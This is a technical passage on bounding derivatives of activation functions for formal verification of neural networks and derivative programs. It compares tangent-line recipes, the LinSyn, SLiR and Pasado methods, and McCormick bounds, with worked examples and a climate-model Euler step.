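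**Mixed intervals, upper line.** The tangent at d has a height at u that falls as d moves from 0 to c. This height starts at 1/4, above p(u), and ends below p(u), so d_u also exists and is unique. A tangent at any d in [0, d_u] lies above the concave middle of the bell. To the left of −c, the line is at least as high as it is at −c, and the curve is lower. Between c and u, the curve minus the line is convex and not positive at either end, so the line stays above the curve. If l ≥ d_u, the curve at l falls at least as steeply as the chord and steepens until c, so it stays below the chord up to c. From c to u, the convexity argument applies again.

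Neither d_l nor d_u has a simple formula, but bisection finds both points reliably because both heights are monotonic. Tangents slightly to the right of d_l or slightly to the left of d_u are also sound, so shifting the computed points in those directions compensates for numerical error.

### Two intervals worked through

On [2, 4] the whole interval lies to the right of c, so the curve is convex. The endpoint values are p(2) ≈ 0.1050 and p(4) ≈ 0.0177, which give the chord a slope of about −0.0437. For the lower line, take the tangent at the midpoint, where p(3) ≈ 0.0452 and p′(3) ≈ −0.0409. With coefficients rounded so that both lines stay sound,

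0.1678 − 0.0409x ≤ σ′(x) ≤ 0.1925 − 0.0437x for x between 2 and 4.

The interval [−1, 4] is mixed. Bisection gives d_l ≈ 3.094 and d_u ≈ 0.549. Since u = 4 exceeds d_l and l = −1 is less than d_u, both lines are tangents. Taking them at d_l and d_u themselves gives

0.1587 − 0.0379x ≤ σ′(x) ≤ 0.2662 − 0.0621x for x between −1 and 4.

The lower line touches the curve at −1 and 3.094, and the upper line touches it at 0.549 and 4.

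Without such a recipe, a verifier can chain bounds it already has. Li and colleagues note that existing software could bound σ′ using lines for the sigmoid, squares and products, and tanh′ = 1 − tanh² using lines for tanh and squares, but they found the results overly conservative. How much looser the chained bounds are depends heavily on the interval. On [2, 4], enclosing s = σ(x) between two lines and then s − s² between two lines gives an area of 0.0417 between the final lines, even with the best choice at each step, compared with 0.0323 for direct lines. On [−1, 4], the areas are 0.877 and 0.356, a factor of about 2.5. Both steps are loose there because the sigmoid is far from straight and s covers most of its range. Since tanh′(x) = 4σ′(2x), the same ratios hold for tanh′ on [1, 2] and [−0.5, 2].

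### Choosing the tangent point

The recipe usually leaves a range of sound tangents, and the best one depends on what the verifier wants to minimize.

The area between two lines over [l, u] is the interval's length times the gap at its midpoint, m, so minimizing the area means minimizing that gap. No sound lower line can exceed p(m) at m. In the convex case, the tangent at m reaches p(m), so it is the best lower line. In the concave case, the tangent at m is the best upper line for the same reason. In the mixed case, when the rule calls for tangents, the best lower one is at m or d_l, whichever is larger, and the best upper one is at m or d_u, whichever is smaller. These are the lines used above.

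Minimizing the largest gap favours parallel lines instead. On a convex interval, the lower line with the smallest maximum distance from the curve has the chord's slope, because its gaps at the two ends are then equal. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use the chord's slope for both lines in every case. They find the tangent points from the cubic equation 2s³ − 3s² + s = k, where k is that slope. On [2, 4] the lower tangent point moves from 3 to about 2.918. The largest gap falls from 0.0189 to 0.0163, while the area hardly changes. Parallel lines are also the form that zonotopes need. On a mixed interval, however, they can cost much more area:

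| Lines for σ′ | Area on [2, 4] | Area on [−1, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Tangents with the smallest area | 0.0323 | 0.356 |
| Parallel lines, Vertovec and colleagues | 0.0325 | 0.515 |
| Example tangent points, Li and colleagues | 0.0323 | 0.564 |
| Chained lines for s and s² | 0.0417 | 0.877 |
| Exact range as two horizontal lines | 0.175 | 1.162 |

The third row uses the tangent points that Li and colleagues suggest as examples. In the mixed case, the lower line is tangent at the point halfway between d_l and u, and the upper line is tangent at a point that moves from 0 to d_u as l moves from −u to d_u. Both lines are sound and quick to compute, but the smallest-area points are a better starting point for an implementation.

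Neither measure accounts for how later layers use the bound. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on σ′(x) + 0.03x for x in [2, 4]. The midpoint tangent gives 0.1242 and the parallel line gives 0.1213. The tangent at about x = 3.37, where σ′ has slope −0.03, gives the exact minimum of 0.1332, because its slope cancels the added term and the sum is constant over the interval. Yet this line is worse by both local measures, with an area of 0.0362 and a largest gap of 0.0318.

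In a network the added term comes from many other neurons, so the verifier has to search for good slopes. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) searches for slopes for the sigmoid itself by letting each line rotate around the curve. The lines through an endpoint and a tangent point limit the rotation, as d_l and d_u do here. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) instead searches for a single rule that places the tangent points differently at each neuron, and scores each candidate rule by the bound it gives for the whole network.

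### Fitting lines and certifying them with a solver

A case analysis takes skill and has to be redone for every new function. LinSyn, the 2022 tool by Paulsen and Wang, was an early attempt to automate it. It needs only the function's formula and the input range, and for an upper line it works as follows:

1. Sample the function at evenly spaced points.
2. Use linear programming to find the line with the least area under it that is above the function at every sample.
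3. Estimate with a local optimizer how far the function rises above this line between the samples, and raise the line by that amount plus a small margin.
4. Ask dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, to prove that the line is sound. If the proof fails, raise the line by another 10⁻⁶ and try again.

Small errors in the first three steps do no harm, because the line's soundness depends only on the solver's proof. The process usually took less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines.

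Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with AutoLiRPA, a general framework that, at the time, split unfamiliar functions into simpler operations and chained their bounds. They measured how often each tool could certify that an image classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the input. On a handwritten-digit network with the GELU activation function, AutoLiRPA certified 1% of cases in 359 seconds, and LinSyn certified 72% in 814 seconds. For an LSTM with standard activations, LinSyn certified 91% and AutoLiRPA 93%. The products in an LSTM multiply functions of two different variables, so chaining their bounds loses little precision.

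LinSyn's weakness is that it needs a new proof for every new slope, so a search for the best slopes would have to call the solver for each neuron at each step.

### Fixing the slope and computing the offset

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, remove this obstacle by making every slope sound from the start. For a function f on [l, u] and any slope k, they set

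b(k) = max over x in [l, u] of f(x) − kx.

If b(k) is the maximum of f(x) − kx over the interval, then f(x) ≤ kx + b(k) throughout it. Using the minimum instead gives a lower line. The search can change k freely because the offset b(k) makes the bound sound for every k. The SLiR method computes this offset in one of two ways.

If the equation f′(x) = k has a finite set of solutions with a known formula, the maximum is at one of them or at an endpoint, so a few evaluations suffice. Otherwise, SLiR encloses f between two piecewise linear functions once, before the search begins. This requires a Lipschitz constant for f, which limits how high f can rise between two neighbouring samples. The algorithm samples again where that limit is highest and repeats until the limit is close enough to the function. During the search, it maximizes over the straight pieces by checking only their ends.

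Many sound slopes are useless because another line is at least as tight everywhere. SLiR therefore keeps k within the range of slopes of the curve's convex hull. For the lower line of σ′ on [2, 4], the range is −0.0800 to −0.0170, the slopes of the tangents at the two ends. For the upper line on [−1, 4], it is −0.0621 to 0.0909. The recipe of Li and colleagues allows no slope above 0 there, because it excludes tangent points to the left of the peak, so SLiR can search more of the useful lines.

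Kern and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of classification problem, with 100 digit images per network. LiSHT is x·tanh(x), and Swish and Mish are also x times a bounded function of x. The top row gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on the number any verifier could prove.

| Images certified | GELU | Swish | Mish | LiSHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
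| No counterexample found | 92 | 86 | 92 | 95 |
| LinSyn | 72 | 76 | not supported | not supported |
| Precomputed lines (later method by Paulsen and Wang) | 70 | 74 | 28 | 11 |
| α-CROWN, slopes optimized | 70 | 47 | 6 | 9 |
| SLiR, before optimization | 72 | 76 | 63 | 81 |
| SLiR, slopes optimized | 75 | 76 | 66 | 86 |

Most of the improvement comes from bounding each function as a whole. Optimizing the slopes adds a few more certified images but is slow. For GELU, SLiR took 647 seconds before optimization and 5,794 in total, compared with 3,488 for optimized α-CROWN. On larger networks for colour images, the gains nearly vanish. SLiR certified 21 images for GELU, against LinSyn's 20, and none for LiSHT. For sigmoid and tanh networks, where α-CROWN has hand-made lines, the exact version of SLiR certified 33 images for sigmoid and 21 for tanh, while α-CROWN certified 33 and 20. Restricting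 the slopes also helps. When Kern and colleagues allowed a wider range, the number of images certified across all six activation functions in the digit test fell from 360 to 340.

These experiments cover activation functions, but the method applies to their derivatives in the same way. For σ′, the equation to solve is the cubic that Vertovec and colleagues use, so the exact version of the method applies.

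It also applies to the derivative of GELU, which is not bell-shaped. GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. The derivative is Φ(x) + xφ(x). It dips to about −0.129, rises to about 1.129 and then settles towards 1, changing its curvature at −2, 0 and 2. A manual case analysis would be considerably longer than the one for the bell. With SLiR, the verifier only has to solve

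(2 − x²)·φ(x) = k.

Substituting w = 1 − x²/2 turns this into w·eʷ = k·e·√(2π)/2. The Lambert W function, available in standard numerical libraries, solves equations of this form, and each solution w ≤ 1 gives x = ±√(2 − 2w). There are at most four such points. An implementation should add a small margin to the offset, because a numerical error in x makes the computed maximum slightly too low. The piecewise linear version also works, with 2φ(0) ≈ 0.798 as the Lipschitz constant.

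For example, take x between 0 and 3 and the slope k = 0.1. The only solution in the interval is x ≈ 1.215, where GELU′(x) − 0.1x is about 0.9980. At the endpoints the same expression is 0.5 and about 0.712. Hence

0.5 + 0.1x ≤ GELU′(x) ≤ 0.9981 + 0.1x for x between 0 and 3.

The two lines can have different slopes. Raising the lower line's slope to 0.1706, just below the chord's, leaves its offset at 0.5 and lifts the line everywhere except at x = 0.

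## Bounding the chain rule in one step

The lines in the previous section bound only f′(x). A derivative program then multiplies f′(x) by y, which is the upstream gradient in reverse mode and the dual part of x in forward mode. Laurel and colleagues bound the product directly, as one function of two variables, g(x, y) = f′(x)·y. Their method, Pasado, uses standard transformers for a program's values and builds new ones only for the derivatives, with separate versions for the product and quotient rules.

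### From a fitted plane to a sound bound

Pasado starts with a range for x and a range for y, which together form a box. It then takes five steps:

1. Evaluate g at evenly spaced grid points in the box.
2. Fit a plane Ax + By + C to these values by linear regression.
3. Compute D, the largest distance between g and the plane anywhere in the box.
4. Compute the exact smallest and largest values of g over the box.
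5. Return the plane plus or minus D, together with the exact interval.

Because D covers the whole box and not just the grid points,

Ax + By + C − D ≤ f′(x)·y ≤ Ax + By + C + D

holds everywhere in it. This is true for any A, B and C, however they were chosen. The sampling only proposes a plane, and D makes it sound. A badly placed grid gives a larger D, never an unsound bound.

A verifier that uses zonotopes substitutes the zonotopes of x and y into the plane's formula and adds the term D·ε_new, where ε_new is a single new noise symbol. A verifier that uses linear bounds uses the two planes directly. Laurel and colleagues' published code includes a version for neural networks that does the regression and root finding with tensor operations.

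Pasado builds on the verifier for recurrent networks in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020). That verifier bounds σ(x)·y, which occurs in LSTMs, and like Pasado it fits a plane to samples and then corrects it. For the lower plane, it uses linear programming to minimize the volume between the plane and the function while keeping the plane below the function at every sample. It then shifts the plane down by its exact maximum violation over the box. It fits the upper plane separately, so the two need not be parallel. As the number of samples grows, the volume approaches the smallest possible with high probability. Regression has no such guarantee, because it minimizes the sum of squared errors instead of the volume.

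An implementation can often make D smaller by shifting the plane. Suppose the error, g minus the plane, ranges from e_min to e_max. Raising C by (e_max + e_min)/2 centres the plane between these extremes and changes the allowance to (e_max − e_min)/2, which is never larger than D. The printed algorithm omits this step, but the paper's numbers include it. In the climate model, one use of the chain rule multiplies 4T³ by a derivative fixed at 1, for T between 275 and 400. The fitted plane is 1,378,673.47T − 304,748,724.48, and its error ranges from about −6.79 million to 9.28 million. The printed formula would give D ≈ 9.28 million, but the zonotope in the paper has a new coefficient of 8.03 million, which is half the distance between the extremes.

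The same example shows why Pasado returns an interval as well as a zonotope. The zonotope allows values down to 67.6 million, while the exact interval starts at 83.2 million. Later steps use the narrower range.

### Finding the largest deviation exactly

Let e(x, y) = f′(x)·y − (Ax + By + C) be the error. Finding its largest absolute value looks like a hard search in two dimensions, since e is neither convex nor concave. Laurel and colleagues show that the search can ignore the inside of the box. They look at the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

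```
H = [ f'''(x)·y   f''(x) ]
    [ f''(x)      0      ]
```

The Hessian of e has determinant −f″(x)². Where f″(x) ≠ 0, this is negative, so any point with zero gradient is a saddle point, not a maximum or minimum. Where f″(x) = 0, the derivative of e with respect to x, f″(x)·y − A, equals −A. If A ≠ 0, the gradient is therefore nonzero, and e has no maximum or minimum there either. (The printed proof omits the factor y from this derivative, but the conclusion still holds.) When the regression returns A = 0, Pasado changes A by less than 10⁻⁹ to make it nonzero.

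The extremes of e therefore lie on the box's four sides. On the two sides where x is fixed, e is linear in y, so its extremes are at the corners. On the two sides where y is fixed, e depends only on x, so its extremes can only be at the corners or at points where f″(x)·y = A.

There is a shorter proof that needs no condition on A. It is our own and does not come from the paper. Fix any x. The error is then an affine function of y, that is, a constant plus a multiple of y. The absolute value of an affine function is convex, so over an interval it is largest at one of the ends. Whatever x is, the largest |e| therefore occurs at y = l_y or y = u_y, the ends of y's range. This leaves two functions of one variable,

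e(x, c) = c·f′(x) − Ax − (Bc + C), with c = l_y or c = u_y.

Each function reaches its minimum and maximum either at an endpoint of x's range or where its derivative, c·f″(x) − A, is zero. If A = 0 and c ≠ 0, the equation becomes f″(x) = 0, which the solver handles the same way.

The sigmoid with A = 0 and B = 0.25 is a case where the Hessian argument's condition fails but the result still holds. Since σ″(0) = 0 and σ′(0) = 0.25, the gradient and the Hessian determinant are both zero along the whole line x = 0, so the Hessian test is inconclusive there. But the error is −C everywhere on that line, including where it meets the two sides, so checking the sides also covers the error on the line.

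The paper states the equation as f″(x) = A/y, which is undefined when y = 0. The range of y often begins or ends at 0, because forward mode starts most inputs with a derivative of 0. On the side y = 0, the error −Ax − C is linear, so only the two corners need checking. An implementation should write the equation as c·f″(x) = A, where c is the value of y on that side, and skip it when c = 0.

On the other side or sides, the verifier solves f″(x) = k with k = A/c. Laurel and colleagues require a solver that is guaranteed to find every solution in the interval, such as bisection or a verified form of Newton's method. For the nine functions they support, the equation reduces to the following:

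| f(x) | Solutions of f″(x) = k |
|---|---|
| exp(x) | x = ln k if k > 0 |
| log(x) | x = 1/√(−k) if k < 0 |
| √x | x = (−4k)^(−2/3) if k < 0 |
| x² | every x if k = 2, otherwise none |
| x³ | x = k/6 |
| x⁴ | x = ±√(k/12) if k ≥ 0 |
| σ(x) | 2s³ − 3s² + s = k, where s = σ(x) |
| tanh(x) | 2t³ − 2t = k, where t = tanh(x) |
| Normal distribution function | x² = −W(−2πk²), with x and k of opposite sign |

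W is the Lambert function from the previous section, and both of its real branches apply. For x² with k = 2, the error is constant along the side, so checking the corners is enough. For the sigmoid, each side has at most two solutions, so computing D takes at most eight evaluations.

A verifier can also avoid solving equations. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) bounds the error of a curve fitted to the sigmoid or tanh by sampling the error densely and adding a margin δ. If the error's slope is at most L, a spacing of δ/L ensures that the error rises by at most δ between samples. The slope of σ′ never exceeds 0.0963, so for x in [−1, 1], y = 1, A = 0 and δ = 0.0001, this takes about 1,900 samples, compared with three evaluations for solving the equation.

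**The exact interval.** Step 4 of Pasado is the same search with A = B = C = 0. The Hessian argument, unlike the shorter proof, then has a gap where f′ and f″ are both zero, as they are for x³ and x⁴ at x = 0. Laurel and colleagues close this gap in the paper's appendix by noting that f′(x)·y is 0 at any such point for every y, so checking one is enough.

A simpler way to compute the interval is to find the exact range of f′ and multiply it by the range of y using ordinary interval multiplication. The result is exact because each factor occurs only once. The interval therefore improves only if the standard method bounds f′ too loosely. In the climate example there is no improvement, because interval arithmetic already bounds 4T³ exactly for positive T.

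### The sigmoid on a square

In the earlier example, σ′(x)·y with x and y in [−1, 1], we can do the regression on a dense grid by hand. Since σ′ is symmetric about 0 and the product changes sign with y, A and C are 0. The best B is the average of σ′ over the interval, (σ(1) − σ(−1))/2 ≈ 0.2311.

With A = 0, the equation to solve is σ″(x) = 0, whose only solution is x = 0. At (0, 1) the error is 0.2500 − 0.2311 = 0.0189. At the corners (−1, 1) and (1, 1) it is 0.1966 − 0.2311 = −0.0345. On the side y = −1 the same errors occur with opposite signs. Hence D = 0.0345, and

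0.2311y − 0.0345 ≤ σ′(x)·y ≤ 0.2311y + 0.0345.

Setting B halfway between the smallest and largest values of σ′, at 0.2233, gives a better pair of parallel planes. The errors at x = 0 and x = ±1 are then equal in size, about 0.0267. No other parallel pair is closer together. For any plane, averaging the error conditions at (0, 1) and (0, −1) gives D ≥ 0.2500 − B, and averaging them over the four corners gives D ≥ B − 0.1966. Adding these inequalities and dividing by two gives D ≥ 0.0267.

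The regression planes are 29% further apart because the average of σ′ is not the middle of its range. The curve is flat near its peak, so more than half of the grid points have values above the middle. A coarser grid happens to do better here because, with five points per side, two of the five x-values are endpoints, which lowers B to 0.2226 and D to 0.0274.

### McCormick bounds

The better planes also come from a standard method for products of two variables. Let p lie between p_l and p_u, and y between l_y and u_y. Since p − p_l and y − l_y are never negative, neither is their product. Multiplying out (p − p_l)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives the first of the four McCormick bounds, and the other three follow in the same way:

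```
p·y ≥ p_l·y + l_y·p − p_l·l_y
p·y ≥ p_u·y + u_y·p − p_u·u_y
p·y ≤ p_u·y + l_y·p − p_u·l_y
p·y ≤ p_l·y + u_y·p − p_l·u_y
```

These inequalities cannot be improved as functions of p and y over a box. They describe the convex hull of all points (p, y, p·y), which is the smallest convex set containing those points. Anstreicher, Burer and Park call this result well known in *Convex Hull Representations for Bounded Products of Variables*.

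A verifier that needs one lower plane can use either McCormick lower bound or a weighted average of the two. Vertovec and colleagues, who use McCormick bounds to multiply the Jacobians of successive layers, weight the two by η and 1 − η, with η between 0 and 1. The average is a sound lower bound because both original bounds are sound.

Let p = σ′(x), with its exact range [0.1966, 0.2500], and take η = 1/2. Since l_y = −1 and u_y = 1, the terms in p cancel. Averaging the two lower bounds gives 0.2233y − 0.0267, and averaging the two upper bounds gives 0.2233y + 0.0267. These are the best parallel planes found earlier. Each is also the best plane by volume on its side, even if the planes need not be parallel, so the linear program of Ryou and colleagues, applied to this function, would approach them too.

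With the per-operation range of σ′ from earlier, [0.0723, 0.5345], the same averaging gives 0.3034y ± 0.2311.

| How the planes were found | Planes for σ′(x)·y | Largest value they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged McCormick, σ′ bounded per operation | 0.3034y ± 0.2311 | 0.5345 |
| Standard zonotope products | 0.2500y ± 0.0534 | 0.3034 |
| Pasado, dense grid | 0.2311y ± 0.0345 | 0.2656 |
| Pasado, five points per side | 0.2226y ± 0.0274 | 0.2500 |
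| Averaged McCormick, exact range of σ′ | 0.2233y ± 0.0267 | 0.2500 |

The zonotope row follows the same formula as the two McCormick rows. Write p₀ and y₀ for the midpoints of the two ranges and r_p and r_y for half their widths. Then

p·y = p₀·y + y₀·p − p₀·y₀ + (p − p₀)(y − y₀),

and the last term lies between −r_p·r_y and r_p·r_y. Replacing it by these limits gives the averaged McCormick bounds, and replacing it by r_p·r_y·ε_new gives the zonotope product. On this square, then, the three rows differ only in the range they use for σ′. A verifier that already has a standard multiplication rule can get the best planes by adding an exact range for f′.

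### The best plane for each slope

When y's range is not centred on 0, the term y₀·p remains, and the verifier loses some precision because it has to replace p by a line in x from the previous section. Regression is not necessarily more precise. For example, on the box with x in [2, 4] and y in [0, 1], a dense grid gives the plane 0.0639 − 0.0213x + 0.0506y. On the side y = 0, the error runs from −0.0213 to 0.0213. On the side y = 1, it is 0.0331 at x = 2, −0.0122 at the root x ≈ 3.756 and −0.0116 at x = 4. The largest absolute error is therefore D = 0.0331, and centring the error range on 0 reduces it to 0.0272.

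The shorter proof suggests a direct construction, again our own. A plane is below g throughout the box exactly when it is below g on the two sides y = l_y and y = u_y, because both are affine in y. Choose any slope A in the x direction and compute

```
b_l = min over x of  l_y·f'(x) − A·x
b_u = min over x of  u_y·f'(x) − A·x
B   = (b_u − b_l) / (u_y − l_y)
C   = b_l − B·l_y
```

Then Ax + By + C is a sound lower plane, and no sound lower plane with the same A is higher anywhere in the box. If y has a single value, B = 0 and C = b_l. Using maxima instead of minima gives the upper plane. Each minimum takes the same few evaluations as before, and the method needs no grid or regression. This extends the method of Kern and colleagues to a second variable.

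The choice of A can also be automated. The lower plane's height at the centre of the box determines the volume beneath the plane. This height is a concave function of A, so a one-dimensional search finds the best value. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (2025) applies the same idea to program analysis in general, replacing a transformer's fixed output with a family of sound outputs and searching that family.

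For the box above, A = 0 is already a best choice for both planes. It gives 0.0176y ≤ σ′(x)·y ≤ 0.1050y, which is the range of σ′ multiplied by y. The next table compares the average distance between the lower and upper planes:

| Planes for x in [2, 4], y in [0, 1] | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Pasado, dense grid, D as printed | 0.066 |
| Pasado, dense grid, centred | 0.054 |
| Averaged McCormick with direct lines for σ′ | 0.052 |
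| Best parallel planes | 0.044 |
| Best separate planes | 0.044 |

Averaging the McCormick bounds is no longer the best choice here, because the first lower bound is 0.0176y and mixing in the second lowers its average height. A zonotope requires parallel planes, but this loses almost no tightness if the planes are 0.0660 − 0.0220x + 0.0610y ± 0.0221.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Laurel and colleagues prove that Pasado's interval is optimal, meaning that no narrower interval contains every value of f′(x)·y over the box. The proof is short because Pasado computes the minimum and maximum exactly. Bounding the same expression one operation at a time with intervals can therefore never give a tighter result.

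This makes the interval part a best transformer in the standard sense. *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (2021) cites a result of Cousot and Cousot that, under reasonable conditions, every operation has a most precise abstract transformer. The theorem does not extend to Pasado's planes, which can be improved, as the sigmoid example shows. There is usually no best single plane, since each of the two McCormick lower bounds is higher than the other in part of the box.

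The theorem also assumes that x and y vary independently, so the correlation loss described earlier remains. In the example with y = σ(x) and x in [−1, 1], the optimal upper bound over the box is 0.1828, while the true maximum is 0.1482.

Planes can recover most of this difference if they slope in the x direction. Regression does not produce such a slope here, because σ′ is symmetric about 0 and A is again 0. An upper plane that ignores x has to reach 0.1828 at the largest y. Choosing A = −0.0483 instead, the construction above gives

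σ′(x)·y ≤ 0.0459 − 0.0483x + 0.2057y.

The verifier also has the bound y = σ(x) ≤ 0.5050 + 0.2350x, the tangent to the sigmoid at 0.5, rounded upward. Substituting this for y makes the two terms in x cancel almost completely, and the bound becomes 0.1499. The plane is no tighter than the optimal interval over the box as a whole, but it gives a better result because it is lower where x and y are both large, and the largest values of y occur there because y increases with x.

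## Bounding the product and quotient rules in one step

When a program multiplies or divides two variables x₁ and x₂, forward mode also has to combine their derivatives, y₁ and y₂:

```
product    x1·x2:   x1·y2 + x2·y1
quotient   x1/x2:   (x2·y1 − x1·y2) / x2²
```

Laurel and colleagues treat the right-hand side of each rule as a function of four variables over the box given by their ranges. Pasado then works as it does for the chain rule, except that it fits the function A·x₁ + B·y₁ + C·x₂ + D·y₂ + E and searches differently for that function's largest error, F.

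### The product rule

The error of the fit contains the products x₁y₂ and x₂y₁ but no squares, so it is affine in each variable when the other three are fixed. As with the chain rule, its absolute value is then largest at an end of that variable's range. From any point of the box, we can therefore move one variable at a time to an end of its range without reducing the absolute error, until we reach a corner. Checking the 2⁴ = 16 corners gives F exactly. Evaluating the expression itself at the same corners gives its smallest and largest values.

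For this rule there is also a closed formula, which the paper does not mention. Write m for the midpoint of a range and r for half its width. The best parallel bounds are

```
m(y2)·x1 + m(x2)·y1 + m(y1)·x2 + m(x1)·y2 − m(x1)·m(y2) − m(x2)·m(y1) ± F
F = r(x1)·r(y2) + r(x2)·r(y1)
```

Regression on an even grid gives the same coefficients, apart from rounding.

The joint bound adds one new noise symbol, where two standard zonotope multiplications would add two, and it uses the best available ranges. If both multiplications used the same ranges, their two coefficients would add up to F, so merging the symbols does not change the width. The interval does not improve either, because each variable occurs only once in x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ and interval arithmetic is already exact.

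The second benefit can be modest. In the earlier example, the zonotope for x² allowed [−2, 4] although the stored interval was [0, 4]. Multiplying it by v in [0, 2] added a new symbol with coefficient 3. The joint bound uses the stored ranges, which lowers this coefficient to 2. The result, 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ + 2ε₃ + 2ε₄, still spans [−6, 8], but older symbols account for more of that width, and later operations may cancel them.

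### The quotient rule

Here the range of x₂ must exclude 0. The expression equals y₁/x₂ − x₁y₂/x₂², so for a fixed x₂ the error is affine in each of x₁, y₁ and y₂ separately. Setting these three to the ends of their ranges leaves eight functions of x₂ alone:

e(x₂) = y₁/x₂ − x₁y₂/x₂² − C·x₂ − constant.

Inside the range of x₂, such a function can have an extreme value only where its derivative, −y₁/x₂² + 2x₁y₂/x₂³ − C, is zero. Multiplying by −x₂³ gives the cubic

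C·x₂³ + y₁·x₂ − 2·x₁·y₂ = 0.

The verifier solves all eight cubics and evaluates the error at the 16 corners and at every root within the range of x₂. Since the cubics have no x₂² term, the roots of each add up to 0, so at most two have the same sign. Each cubic therefore contributes at most two points, and F takes at most 32 evaluations. For the exact interval, all coefficients of the linear function are 0 and the only candidate is x₂ = 2x₁y₂/y₁.

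Checking only the corners can give an unsound upper bound. For example, let x₁ = y₁ = y₂ = 1 and let x₂ range from 1 to 4, so that the expression is (x₂ − 1)/x₂². It is 0 at x₂ = 1 and 0.1875 at x₂ = 4, but it reaches 0.25 at the candidate x₂ = 2. Applying interval arithmetic to each operation gives [0, 3], which is 12 times as wide as the exact range, [0, 0.25].

Laurel and colleagues reach the same candidate points through a longer argument. They show that the Hessian in four variables has determinant 1/x₂⁸, which rules out extremes inside the box, and then check the box's three-, two- and one-dimensional faces. On some faces the argument fails for particular coefficients, so they add conditions, such as requiring that 1/B not equal either end of x₂'s range. If a condition fails, the algorithm changes the coefficients very slightly, as it does for the chain rule.

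The affine argument needs none of these conditions, at least two of which contain errors in the published version. The derivation in the appendix by Laurel and colleagues gives x₁ ≠ −D/B², but the stated condition has A² instead of B². The condition on y₂ has the wrong sign. An implementation that copies these conditions is still sound, because the candidate points are correct for any coefficients.

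### One step of the climate model

The climate model uses all three rules. An Euler step, the simplest way to advance a differential equation in time, computes the next temperature as

T₁ = T₀ + h·(Q(1 − α) − e·T₀⁴)/R.

Laurel and colleagues use a step size h of 0.025, a starting temperature T₀ between 275 and 400, and a heat capacity R between 2.65 and 2.95. The emissivity e lies between 0.6 and 0.9 times the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, or 3.402·10⁻⁸ to 5.103·10⁻⁸. The incoming sunlight Q and the reflected share α are constants. By hand, the derivative is

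∂T₁/∂T₀ = 1 − 0.1·e·T₀³/R.

The subtracted term rises with e and T₀ and falls with R, so the exact limits are

```
1 − 0.1 · 5.103·10⁻⁸ · 400³ / 2.65  ≈ 0.8768
1 − 0.1 · 3.402·10⁻⁸ · 275³ / 2.95  ≈ 0.9760
```

An automatic analysis does not have this formula. It has the program lines that the three rules produce, and the method used to bound them makes a difference:

| Method | Range of 4eT₀³ | Range of ∂T₁/∂T₀ |
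|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [2.83, 13.07] | [0.862, 0.978] |
| Zonotopes, standard products | [0.01, 13.07] | [0.868, 1.013] |
| Pasado | [2.83, 13.07] | [0.877, 0.976] |
| Exact | [2.83, 13.07] | [0.877, 0.976] |

Interval arithmetic loses precision only in the quotient rule. Since R does not depend on T₀, its derivative is 0 and the rule computes −4eT₀³·R/R². Interval arithmetic treats R and R² as independent, so it combines R = 2.95 in the numerator with R = 2.65 in the denominator. The largest rate of change becomes 13.07·2.95/2.65² ≈ 5.49 instead of 13.07/2.65 ≈ 4.93. A compiler that detects that R's derivative is 0 could fix this by cancelling one R. Pasado does not need this simplification because it finds the extremes of the whole quotient.

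**Zonotopes** lose more precision, and lose it earlier in the calculation. Standard multiplication gives T₀³ a lower bound of 12.9 million, although its true minimum is 20.8 million. Multiplying by e brings the lower bound of 4eT₀³ close to 0, and multiplying by R then takes the product's lower bound below 0. The final bound allows a derivative above 1, wrongly implying that a difference in starting temperature could grow.

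Pasado's exact result comes from its interval. Its zonotope alone would allow values up to about 1.00, partly because of a poor fit in the product rule. The regression there returned a coefficient of 0 for the emissivity, while the closed formula gives about 170 million. The likely cause is the difference in scale, since the emissivity is about 10⁻⁸ and other variables in the same regression exceed 10⁹. Because of this error, the new noise symbol has a coefficient of 2.17, compared with 0.73 for the best fit. The best fit would assign the other 1.44 to the emissivity's own symbol, where later operations could cancel it. An implementation should rescale every variable to [−1, 1] before fitting, or use the closed formula.

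### Twelve steps

Laurel and colleagues also bounded the derivative over 12 steps, with α = 0.35 instead of 0.3. Pasado's bound stays positive throughout, which proves that the final temperature rises with the starting temperature. The interval and zonotope bounds do not, so neither method can prove this. Pasado took 0.25 seconds, zonotopes 0.068 and intervals 0.0044.

After the first step, interval subtraction becomes a new source of imprecision. If d is the derivative so far, the Euler program computes the next one as d − h·(4eT³·d)/R, and interval subtraction combines the smallest d in one place with the largest d in the other. Suppose that every step multiplies the derivative by a factor in the exact range [0.8768, 0.9760]. The product of 12 such factors is at least 0.206, but with interval subtraction the lower limit falls below 0 at the ninth step, even if the range for the subtracted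 term is exact. Exact intervals for the three rules are therefore not enough over many steps. Pasado also needs its linear bounds, which express both occurrences of d in the same noise symbols so that they partly cancel.

Factoring out d makes the problem easy. The next derivative is d·(1 − 4heT³/R), and the bracketed factor is positive whenever the temperature is below about 800. One Euler step can raise the temperature by at most 2.3, so the temperature stays below 430 for all 12 steps and the factor stays positive. This proves the property for the Euler solver without any special transformer. The example is therefore best read as a test of how much precision software keeps when it applies the rules of calculus mechanically.

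### Reverse mode

Reverse mode uses special cases of the same rules. Let z̄ be the upstream gradient at z.

- For z = a·b, the two updates b·z̄ and a·z̄ are each the product rule with one of its products missing. Only four corners remain, and the best parallel bounds are the averaged McCormick bounds from the previous section.
- For z = a/b, the backward pass adds z̄/b to ā. This is the chain rule for the logarithm, whose derivative is 1/b.
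- The same division adds −a·z̄/b² to b̄, which is the quotient rule with y₁ = 0. The cubic becomes C·x₂³ = 2·x₁·y₂, so each of the remaining cases has a single candidate, a cube root.

### Attention, softmax and normalization

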